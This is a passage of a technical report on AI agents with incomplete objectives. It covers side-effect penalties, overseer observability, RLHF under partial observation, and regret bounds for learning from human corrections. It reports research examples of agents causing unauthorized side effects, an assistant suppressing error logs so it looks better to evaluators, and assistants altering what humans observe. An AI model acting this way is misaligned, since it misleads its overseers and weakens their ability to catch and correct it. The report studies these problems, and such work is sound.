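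Both measures work without a list of what the principal cares about, but they need a description of the world that includes those things. If the recommender's data contain no information about community well-being, the agent cannot distinguish two states that differ only in well-being, whatever auxiliary rewards it uses. Exact relative reachability also requires a simulator and a comparison of every pair of states, which is impractical outside small environments.

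Penalties based on the size of a change also ignore whether the change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant, where an agent penalized for each kilogram of waste may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty still treats every kilogram alike. The designer has to supply some notion of value, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

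*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary value functions with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the strength of the penalty after each observed success or failure. The method protects an unlisted attribute only if at least one overseer's score depends on that attribute.

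### Asking which attributes may change

An agent could also ask the user which unmentioned features it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the environment's features into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The agent leaves the last group unchanged until the user gives permission. This keeps Proposition 2's restriction but adds a procedure for relaxing it.

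Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because its best plan would leave them alone whatever the user said.

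If the agent can ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the value it could have gained with the best question minus the value it gains with the one it asks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search with less computation. A greedy method often did as well when k was small, but did worse when there were many relevant carpets and the agent could ask about several.

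A follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers agents that start without any safe plan. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The 2018 method assumes that the agent has a complete model of its environment, including every feature, so only the user's permissions are missing. It also defines a change as a departure from the initial value. If a tree were growing, the agent would therefore have no safe plan, or would have to keep cutting it back to its initial size, until the user permitted the change.

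Questions cannot reveal a feature that the agent's model lacks or treats as unimportant. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, without knowing that this is penalized. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or altering the environment so that the side effect does less harm. The problem is harder when the principal cannot name the attribute either.

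### Reading preferences from the world

Shah and colleagues infer the missing preferences from the state of the environment. If people have lived in a room full of fragile vases and none is broken, they probably care about the vases. The algorithm evaluates the histories that could have led to the present state and selects the preferences that make this state most probable. It then adds the inferred preferences to the stated objective.

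In the toy-train room, the algorithm learned to avoid breaking the train but attached no value to its position, so the robot left it running. The algorithm also handled a case in which the world needed to change. The train ran on two batteries, one of which was already gone, and the robot's stated task was only to reach a door. The algorithm inferred that somebody wanted the train to run, and the robot supplied the second battery. Agents penalized for deviations or for lost reachability treated supplying the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

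The method needs a list of possible features and a model of how the environment changes, but not a list of which features matter. It also needs evidence that people have shaped the state. When the algorithm was given the person's starting position, it failed to infer that they wanted a vase far from their route kept intact, since they would not have broken it either way. Assuming that the person might have started anywhere corrected this mistake. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that preference. The recommender may be a similar case, because its initial diversity comes from a chronological or random ranking, which is little evidence of whether anybody values diversity.

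The 2025 paper *Inferring the Unspoken* uses past behaviour instead of a single state to infer preferences. A household agent receives an ambiguous instruction, such as to prepare an apple, along with a few unlabelled demonstrations. The agent has to work out which pattern in the demonstrations applies to the current task, so it can recover only preferences that the demonstrations reveal.

### Side effects of current agents

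Language-model agents often change things they weren't asked to change, even in environments far simpler than a community of users. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks. Unauthorized side effects occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with built-in traps. Measuring only task completion would miss these failures. The benchmark can detect them because it specifies what the user has authorized in each task, whereas an agent in ordinary use must infer much of this from the request.

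Even a complete record of changes may not be enough. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which just reading something removes an option that the agent needs later and cannot restore within the task. Recent side-effect tests check for actions that change the state and count an unnecessary read as a wasted step at most. Relative reachability could detect the lost option only if the agent's model included the consequences of reading.

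## What the overseer must be able to observe

At the start of each round in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, the principal sees the whole history of the state and chooses a proxy to suit it. That choice can draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- The *level* of each attribute, such as how much well-being the community has now.
- The *sensitivity* of each attribute, which also depends on the utility function U and the resource function C.
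- The *direction* of true utility, meaning whether things are getting better or worse overall.

Levels alone don't reveal sensitivities. At the recommender's starting state, well-being (D) is 6.78 and has a sensitivity of 0.074, so the designers leave it out of the proxy. If they cared four times as much about well-being, they would see the same four levels, but its sensitivity would be 0.295, higher than the 0.25 for ad revenue (A) and engagement quality (B), and they should mention it first. The same would be true if an extra unit of well-being used only a quarter as much of the budget.

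Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 require the principal to know the attribute levels and enough about the sensitivities to separate the top J attributes from the rest. Proposition 5 requires knowing the levels and the two extremes of the sensitivity ranking. In each case the principal must also know how to weight the mentioned attributes against each other. Knowing only whether things have got better or worse is not enough for any of these results, although people can often tell that things have got worse without knowing which attribute is responsible.

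### Could this principal write the full objective?

A NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function U. A principal who had U could give it to the agent and would not need to revise the objective. The referee added that people often don't know which attributes matter most to them, and that C is hard to obtain in a complex environment. The referee asked how to approximate the sensitivities without U and C, and wrote after the rebuttal that it had not really addressed these comments.

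Neth raises a similar objection about measurement. The most sensitive attributes change with the state, so any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, and the principal must be able to measure them all. But people use proxies because some things are difficult or impossible to measure. Proposition 5 also requires holding some attributes constant, which is hard if nobody can measure them.

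One possible reply is that the principal needs only local knowledge. The revision rule uses the utility function's sensitivity to each attribute at the current state, not its value at every possible state. The recommender's designers need to judge whether a little more ad revenue is worth the resulting loss of diversity (C) today, which doesn't require a formula for the worth of diversity at every level.

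These judgements can be rough while there is still much utility to gain. At the start, A and B are 3.4 times as sensitive as C and D, so the designers will rank them correctly if each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. The estimates must be within a factor of 1.2 once utility has reached 19.66, and within about 2% at 19.996, but by then a mistake in a short round loses very little utility.

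The reply shows that the principal doesn't need a global formula. But the principal still has to estimate every sensitivity in every round. The referee's objection also still applies on a smaller scale. A principal who knows what a little more of each attribute is worth today could give the agent a weighted sum of all L attributes, which would be a good objective for a short round. Only the limit of J attributes per proxy rules this out.

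That limit makes most sense as a limit on what the agent can measure while it works. The designers could survey the community every few months, but a system that ranks posts every second cannot wait for the next survey. Revising the objective would then be a way to use slow, expensive measurements to guide a system that acts quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the limit to both engineering and cognitive constraints, but only the engineering constraints are easy to reconcile with a principal who knows every sensitivity. On either reading, the principal must be able to measure everything that matters at least occasionally.

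### A hidden attribute

Suppose the designers cannot see well-being at all. They try to balance A, B and C, using A + B as the proxy because A and B look the most sensitive. As in an earlier run, the agent drains well-being before it draws on diversity.

| A and B (each) | C | Visible total | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 10.78 | 6.78 | 17.56 |
| 4 | 6.78 | 14.78 | 4.69 | 19.47 |
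| 5 | 6.78 | 16.78 | 2.00 | 18.78 |
| 5.77 | 5.77 | 17.32 | 0 | 17.32 |

The visible total rises from 10.78 to 17.32, and the three visible attributes end perfectly balanced. But D falls to 0, and true utility ends at 17.32, lower than it started. Shorter rounds would not help, because the designers would see the same improvement in smaller steps.

The designers cannot fix this by being more suspicious, because the same observations could also accompany a rise in true utility. Suppose the budget is 146 instead of 100, so that the starting state leaves 46 units unused. An efficient agent then uses the spare resources to raise A and B, reduces diversity slightly at the end, and leaves well-being at 6.78. The designers see the same figures for A, B and C, but true utility rises to 24.10.

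Revisions can depend only on what the principal sees, so a principal who sees the same history in two worlds must make the same revisions in both. With a budget of 100, it is best to stop when A and B reach 4.24, where utility is 19.51. With a budget of 146, stopping there would forgo another 2.05 of utility. No rule that revises the proxy based only on A, B and C can therefore get the best result in both worlds.

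Until A and B reach 4.24, however, the designers lose nothing by not knowing which world they are in, because A + B is a good proxy in both. Ambiguity about the state need not cause a loss, but when the possible states have conflicting best actions, some regret is unavoidable even for a decision-maker who knows the dynamics exactly. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated physical system whose orientation is hidden, pairing states that produce identical observations but have opposite best actions.

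*Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) similarly examines whether observation preserves the distinctions a task needs. In one of its examples, corridors of different depths produce the same image in an idealized camera, so no amount of training could recover the depth from the image alone. In the recommender case, the overseer must be able to tell whether well-being is falling.

Knowledge of the resource function can sometimes replace observation. If the designers knew that the budget was 100 and that the agent was using all of it, they could calculate the hidden attribute:

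D = √(100 − A² − B² − C²)

They would then notice the decline without measuring well-being. With two hidden attributes, the same calculation would give only the sum of their squares, and the agent could deplete one while the other grew.

Otherwise the designers need a new source of information. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that an extra evaluator adds information only if it can distinguish two cases that the existing evaluators together cannot. More detailed statistics on ad revenue would therefore help here only if they happened to vary with well-being. Asking the agent has a similar limit, because an agent's reports about itself cannot distinguish situations that look the same to it.

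### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding scheme called "chill optimization". The principal builds the best proxy they can and lets the agent optimize it. If true utility starts to fall, the principal stops the agent, tries to build a better proxy and begins again. The principal needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, so an overall sense that things are getting worse might be enough.

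In the hidden-attribute example, this would be enough to prevent most of the loss. If A and B rise by 0.5 each per round, utility first falls in the fifth round, from 19.47 to 19.46. Designers who notice the drop at once keep nearly all of the gain without ever measuring well-being.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak. Neth points out that the scheme may not reach the best state, or even improve on the starting state, because a bad proxy can lower utility immediately. It only prevents the principal from optimizing a failing proxy indefinitely. It also does little to help build the next proxy, because knowing whether true utility is rising or falling doesn't reveal which attribute is responsible. At 19.46, the designers would know that something was wrong, but every attribute they could see would be stable or improving.

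Neth's main worry is that people may not know the direction either. If utility depends on things nobody can measure, it may be hard to tell whether it is rising or falling overall, and the effects of optimization may be delayed. Delay is harmful in the example because the decline accelerates. If the designers learn of each change one round late, they stop at 18.78. With a two-round delay, they stop at 17.28, when well-being is already gone and they would have done better not to start.

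A principal who correctly and promptly judges that things are getting worse must still work out whether the agent is the cause. In the model, every change comes from the agent, but in practice true utility can also fall because of a natural disaster or hostile parties. A principal who then stops the agent may be giving up a real benefit. Good luck elsewhere can also hide harm from optimizing the proxy. To separate these effects, the principal would need an inaction baseline, meaning the true utility that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

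Neth considers the scheme plausible for public policy but notes that a failing policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons. For AI, the scheme also assumes that the system lets people switch it off.

### Feedback from evaluators who see only part

The hidden-attribute example has a counterpart in RLHF, where evaluators may see only part of the behaviour they judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened from observations and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. The paper shows that if a given state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value, even with unlimited data.

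Theorem 4.5 describes what can go wrong. Suppose one policy is best in truth but not in appearance, and another is best in appearance but not in truth. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that RLHF selects must then show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates it more, and its apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates it less, and its true value is lower.

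Apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so this difference is larger for it, which means that its average overestimate is larger, its average underestimate is smaller, or both.

In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator is unsure whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. The values in the table are calculated from the paper's formulas. The probability that the installation succeeds is 0.5 in the trusting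 case and 0.1 in the suspicious case, and the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure is 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

| Plan | True value, trusting case | Apparent value, trusting case | True value, suspicious case | Apparent value, suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

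With a trusting evaluator, RLHF selects a plan that suppresses errors (deceptive inflation). With a suspicious evaluator, it selects an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up (overjustification). Suspicion doesn't replace observation, because a suspicious evaluator also penalizes harmless silence.

The recommender fits the same definitions. If the designers assume that well-being stays at 6.78, the final state seems to be worth 24.10 but is actually worth 17.32, while the balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) seems to be worth only 21.78. The final state therefore counts as deceptive inflation, although the agent has done nothing to mislead anyone.

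Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats the evaluator as if they had seen everything. Theorem 5.2 shows that if a learner knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, it could infer the value of every history from the evaluator's choices, up to a constant and any change in values that cancels out in all of the evaluator's expectations. Lang and colleagues call these changes the *ambiguity*.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the value of success without it would not change any of the evaluator's choices. A learner that settled on these values would suppress errors, even if it had a perfect model of the evaluator.

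A similar example with NumPy, a Python library, has no ambiguity. The only two histories that look alike are a successful installation with a quiet log and stopping after Python. The states in the second history also occur in histories the evaluator can identify, so the learner can work out the second history's value and then deduce the first's from the average of the two values. An overseer therefore sometimes does not need to see an outcome directly, if its value follows from what they do see.

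In tests on four settings of these examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the theory predicted remaining ambiguity there. By Theorem 5.4, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred values.

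Real evaluators rarely assign probabilities to complete histories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs about features, which are close to what this report calls attributes. The vector λ(ξ) lists the actual strength of each feature in a history ξ, and the vector ε(o) lists the strength the evaluator believes each feature has, given an observation o. True value is a weighted sum of the actual strengths, and feedback applies the same weights to the believed strengths.

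By their Proposition 2.7, the remaining ambiguity consists of the differences in true value that come from changing the weights without changing any feedback. Theorem 2.11 says that the ambiguity disappears if the believed vectors span the real ones, so that for every history there are numbers Z with

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) × ε(o)

where the sum covers all observations. The beliefs don't have to be accurate, but the learner has to know them. For instance, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand on video approved because it seemed to grasp a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what they believed could credit the approval to grasping.

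In the recommender example, the condition fails if the evaluators assume that well-being always equals diversity, because their feedback then reveals only the sum of the two weights. Showing them cases, even simulated ones, in which they believe well-being and diversity differ would separate the weights. The evaluators would never have to observe well-being in the running system, but the learner would have to measure it there to apply the weights.

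Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also prove that a substitute model is enough if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent all the values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but leave the empirical work to others.

### When the agent affects what the overseer sees

The agent's actions may also determine what the overseer can observe. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant with the right goals would ever reduce the human's information. In their model, the assistant and the human share one reward function, but only the human knows its parameters. An action *interferes* with observations if some other action has the same effects on the world and the reward but gives the human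 more information.

Theorem 4.2 shows that if the assistant sees nothing that the human cannot see, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference. For example, suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it did not. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human skips it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success, for an expected value of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF in Lang and colleagues' example rewarded hiding the errors.

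An assistant with private information may need to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose the human sees a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If the assistant cannot send messages, its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. In some games, every optimal pair of strategies requires such interference (Proposition 4.4). The need disappears if the assistant can send unlimited messages without reducing the payoff (Theorem 4.5).

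Theorem 4.7 shows that interference is never necessary if one judges the assistant's whole strategy instead of single actions. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Without that knowledge, they only lose information. What an overseer can learn from an observation therefore depends on what they know about the agent that produced it.

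An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses between two computers that both specialize in ordinary processors. The user cares much more about whether a computer specializes in graphics chips, and the assistant will later make that choice for them. The assistant can find out which kind they prefer by making one computer look like a graphics machine. Proposition 5.2 shows that in some games, either the assistant must interfere in this way or the human must give up immediate reward to send a signal. Theorem 5.3 shows that neither is necessary if both sides can communicate freely.

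More information can even be harmful when the human makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page reveals which option is better and its exact value, while a short summary reveals only which is better. In the model, people choose wrongly more often when the options seem closer in value. They therefore often choose wrongly when the manual shows that the better option is worth only 1, but rarely with the summary, which always leaves them comparing an expected value of 4 with 0. At the error rate in the paper's example, the summary yields 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86. By Proposition 6.3, for any such error rate, there are games where the best assistant must withhold information, even though neither side knows anything that the other doesn't.

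## Regret guarantees when the overseer corrects the agent's choices

A principal often finds it easier to point to something better than to rank sensitivities in every round. For example, a designer who cannot say what diversity is worth may still be able to rearrange a page of recommendations into one they prefer. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) prove in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* that an agent can learn from such corrections, and that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero if the corrections are good enough.

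### Proposals and corrections

In round t, the agent observes a context x_t, such as a search query, and proposes an option y_t, such as a ranking of web pages. The human returns an option ȳ_t that they prefer to y_t. It doesn't have to be the best one, and the agent never learns how much either option is worth.

A fixed list of features φ(x, y) describes each option in its context. Utility is linear in these features, so U(x, y) = w\* · φ(x, y), which is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The agent knows the features but not the true weights w\*. Its algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

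1. Propose the option with the highest current score, w_t · φ(x_t, y).
2. Receive the human's correction ȳ_t.
3. Add the difference in features to the weights: w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

The recommender's utility is linear, so we can run the algorithm on a version of the example in which the agent may pick any feasible state in every round, whatever it picked before. In this run, each correction closes at least half the gap to the best state. The first number in each pair is the value for ad revenue (A) and engagement quality (B), and the second is the value for diversity (C) and well-being (D).

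| Round | Proposal | True utility | Correction | True utility of correction | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6.78 | 17.56 | 3, 6.40 | 18.81 | 1, −0.38 |
| 2 | 7.07, 0 | 14.14 | 6.78, 2 | 17.56 | 0.71, 1.62 |
| 3 | 2.83, 6.48 | 18.62 | 4, 5.83 | 19.66 | 1.88, 0.97 |
| 4 | 6.28, 3.25 | 19.06 | 5.9, 3.90 | 19.59 | 1.50, 1.62 |
| 5 | 4.81, 5.18 | 19.99 | | | |

The first correction lowers C and D slightly, so the agent gives them negative weights and next proposes a state with no diversity or well-being. The second correction fixes this mistake. By the fifth round, the proposal is nearly optimal, even though the human never states a weight or a sensitivity.

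### The regret bound

Regret in a round is the utility of the best option, y\*_t, minus the utility of the proposal. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if

U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α × (U(y\*_t) − U(y_t)) − ξ_t

where α is above 0 and at most 1, and the error ξ_t is never negative. In other words, the correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from the error. The algorithm doesn't need to know either quantity. If no option's feature vector is longer than R, Theorem 1 states that after T rounds

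average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) × Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T)

The proof, which first appeared in Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, measures how long the learned weight vector can get and how far it must point towards w\*:

1. Each update adds a vector no longer than 2R. The agent proposed the option with the highest score, so this vector never points in the direction of the current weights. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and their length after T rounds is at most 2R√T.
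2. Each update also raises w · w\* by exactly U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t), the improvement the human made. After T rounds, w · w\* is the sum of all these improvements.
3. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T.
4. By the definition of α-informative feedback, the improvements add up to at least α times the total regret, minus the errors. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

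Eventually, the human has no large improvements left to make. If the corrections are informative, this can only be because the agent's proposals have become good.

Suppose R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, so utilities lie between −1 and 1, and α is 0.5. Without errors, average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. An average error of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound, however many rounds there are.

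Any feedback satisfies the definition if the errors are large enough, so the theorem is only informative when they are small. An overseer who can't see well-being might replace (5, 5, 5, 5) with (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), which looks better but is worth 2.68 less. The error in that round is at least 2.68, and if this happens every round, the bound never falls below 2.68/0.5 = 5.36 for an α of 0.5. Random mistakes matter less, because the condition only has to hold on average over the overseer's possible responses, in which case the bound applies to expected regret.

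Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that the rate 1/√T cannot be improved in general. In their example, each round introduces a new feature, and the agent must choose between it and its opposite. The true weight can always favour the option the agent rejects. Each mistake loses 2/√T of value when ‖w\*‖ is 1, which equals the upper bound for perfect corrections.

### Updating less often

If the agent updates its weights only every k rounds, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √k. With k = 25, the figure of 0.4 after 100 rounds becomes 2.0, which is the whole range of utility, so the bound guarantees nothing.

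The new term equals 2R‖w\*‖/(α√(T/k)), where T/k is the number of updates. An agent that has updated 100 times therefore has the same bound on average regret whether each update covers one round or 25, but in the second case it has had 25 times as many rounds to lose utility in. Waiting longer between updates slows learning, but the guarantee still holds. In Proposition 4 of the attribute model, by contrast, rounds that are too long can make every revision come too late.

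### Whether people give informative corrections

To test the main assumption, Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 undergraduates who each used Google to answer ten questions. For each question a student answered, they constructed a correction by moving every result the student had clicked to the top of the first ranking. Five assessors had judged how relevant the results were.

By a standard measure of ranking quality, the corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the ranking unchanged. Corrections were also reliable when students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order or with the first two swapped.

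This is good evidence that clicks usually point in the right direction, at least for a small group of students and simple questions. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's condition, which also concerns the size of the improvement. A correction that always helps but closes only 1% of the gap has an α of 0.01, which makes the bound 100 times as large as for perfect corrections.

Simulations with a set of search rankings matched the theorem's predictions. Regret approached zero when a linear utility generated the corrections, but levelled off above zero when they followed people's relevance ratings, which no linear utility fitted exactly.

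Implicit feedback on language models seems to be noisier. Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read answers (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026). These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Liu, Zhang and Choi extracted feedback from logs of real conversations and found that it improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025).

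Edits are closer to coactive learning because the user returns a complete improved text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from such edits.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends the approach to any correction that designers can translate into a loss for each action, such as "stay away from doors". If the best action under this loss closes a fraction α of the gap, total regret is again at most proportional to √T/α. The proof also assumes that some setting of the agent's weights fits nearly all of the corrections. That assumption fails for the paper's translation of coactive learning, so the paper uses Shivaswamy and Joachims' proof for that case.

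In a test of the method, a simulated car followed paths through three houses, with programs as teachers. The loss fell almost to zero for every type of feedback in one house, but levelled off well above zero in the other two. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the threshold at which the teacher gave corrections.

### Finite total regret

The preference perceptron's average regret approaches zero, but its total regret can keep growing. With the numbers above, the bound on the total is 40 after 100 rounds and 400 after 10,000. The lower bound rules out a better guarantee only when new features keep appearing. With a fixed number of features, d, the agent can do much better.

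Most of the relevant results come from online inverse linear optimization. In each round, the human chooses from a set of options, and the agent tries to recommend options as good as the human's choices without knowing the human's fixed linear weights. The standard version assumes that the human always picks the best option. Under this assumption, and with limits on the size of the options and weights, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose total regret grows no faster than d × ln T, where d is the number of weights and T is the number of rounds.

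Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) remove the dependence on T from the regret bound in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. They compare the agent to a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient, then sees which one the senior physician chooses. If total regret grows with T, even slowly, the resident keeps doing harm over a long career. A bound that does not depend on T limits the resident's total harm, however long the career lasts.

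*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bound so far. If all feature vectors and the true weight vector have length at most 1, total regret stays below 13√d over any number of rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) shows that no algorithm can guarantee less than √d after d or more rounds, so only the constant can be improved.

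The preference perceptron adds the full difference in features to its weights after every correction. The algorithms of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also track which directions earlier corrections have explored. They change the weights a lot in new directions and only a little in directions already explored. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm stops limiting changes in a direction once its estimate has moved far enough in that direction.

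Cai and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't need the human to choose the best option. The human's choice only has to be at least as good as the agent's recommendation, and regret then measures the shortfall relative to that choice. Gupta and colleagues' proof has the same property. Error-free α-informative corrections meet this requirement and close at least a fraction α of the gap, so total regret relative to the best option must stay below 13√d/α. The table compares the two bounds for four features and an α of 0.5:

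| Rounds | Total regret, preference perceptron | Average | Total regret, Gupta and colleagues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.04 | 52 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.004 | 52 | 0.00005 |

The newer bound is lower from round 170 onwards, but it requires that the human never make the recommendation worse. In the web-search study, clicks made it worse for about 10% of queries.

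*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a bound that allows for such mistakes. If D is the total utility that the human's choices lose relative to the best options, the agent's total shortfall relative to the human is at most a constant times √d + d^(1/4) × √D. If the human loses the same amount in every round, D grows in proportion to T. The agent's average shortfall relative to the human then still shrinks to zero as T grows, but the bound no longer ensures that its average shortfall relative to the best option does.

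### Counting surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent whose stated objective is incomplete, whereas the agent in coactive learning starts without any objective. In each task, the human wants to maximize the sum of a task reward, which the agent knows, and a background reward θ\*, which the agent does not know and which is the same in every task. For instance, the task reward may favour parallel parking without penalizing the car for boxing in its neighbours.

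The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of surprises is at most proportional to d² × log(d/ε), even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains θ\*, and acts as if the centre were θ\*. After each surprise, the demonstration rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and the algorithm fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With four features, this reduces the volume by at least 9.5%. Because demonstrations only follow losses above ε, they never rule out rewards very close to θ\*. The volume therefore cannot shrink forever, so the number of surprises is finite.

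If the agent may design the tasks, it can identify the background reward much faster. Each demonstration halves the possible range of every state's reward, so the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to log(1/ε).

These results require more of both the agent and the human than coactive learning does. The agent must know how each environment works, and the human must notice every loss above ε and demonstrate optimal behaviour. Total regret can still be infinite when the number of surprises is finite, because the agent may keep losing up to ε in every task without surprising the human.

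### Stop signals and people who are still learning

An overseer who can only stop the agent gives it even less information, because a stop shows that something was wrong but not what would have been better. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give the example of a simulated lander whose overseer intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

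Their method adds a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already does part of the task. The resulting policy provably leads to no more interventions than the earlier one, and to fewer unless the earlier one already had the minimum. This holds because the earlier policy has a penalty of zero, so a policy with more interventions would score worse than keeping the earlier one. The overseer may tolerate many policies that differ widely in true utility, so this guarantee does not bound regret.

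*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where an agent watches a person who is still learning to choose well. If the person's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), an agent that always copies the person's previous action has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T).

The agent may still fail to learn how much the person values each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating these values, there is a learner of this kind for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. The agent can recover the values if the person instead keeps choosing worse options occasionally, with probabilities that depend on those values. Otherwise, the agent can learn what to do in a familiar situation without gaining an objective it could use elsewhere.

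### When damage carries over

The attribute model and coactive learning make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Attribute model | Coactive learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the human supplies | The attributes to mention and the weights between them | An option better than the proposal |
| What is wrong with the objective | It omits attributes | Its weights are wrong |
| True utility | Concave | Linear in a fixed list of features |
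| How far the agent may move in a round | A short distance, unless it keeps unmentioned attributes fixed | Any distance |
| Where the next round starts | The state the agent has produced | A new context, whatever the agent did |

Coactive learning therefore mainly corrects wrong weights. If the list lacks a feature that matters, the human's corrections will not fit any linear utility in the listed features, and the errors may never go away. Adding features to the list is a separate problem. The bounds also assume that w\* is fixed, so they do not cover an agent that changes what the human wants.

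The last row of the table shows why the agent may move so far. In the recommender run, the second proposal eliminated diversity and well-being, causing a loss of 5.86 in that round and none afterwards. If lost well-being could not be restored, the best reachable state would be worth 17.32. Even without further mistakes, the agent would then lose 2.68 in every round, and its average regret would approach 2.68 instead of zero.

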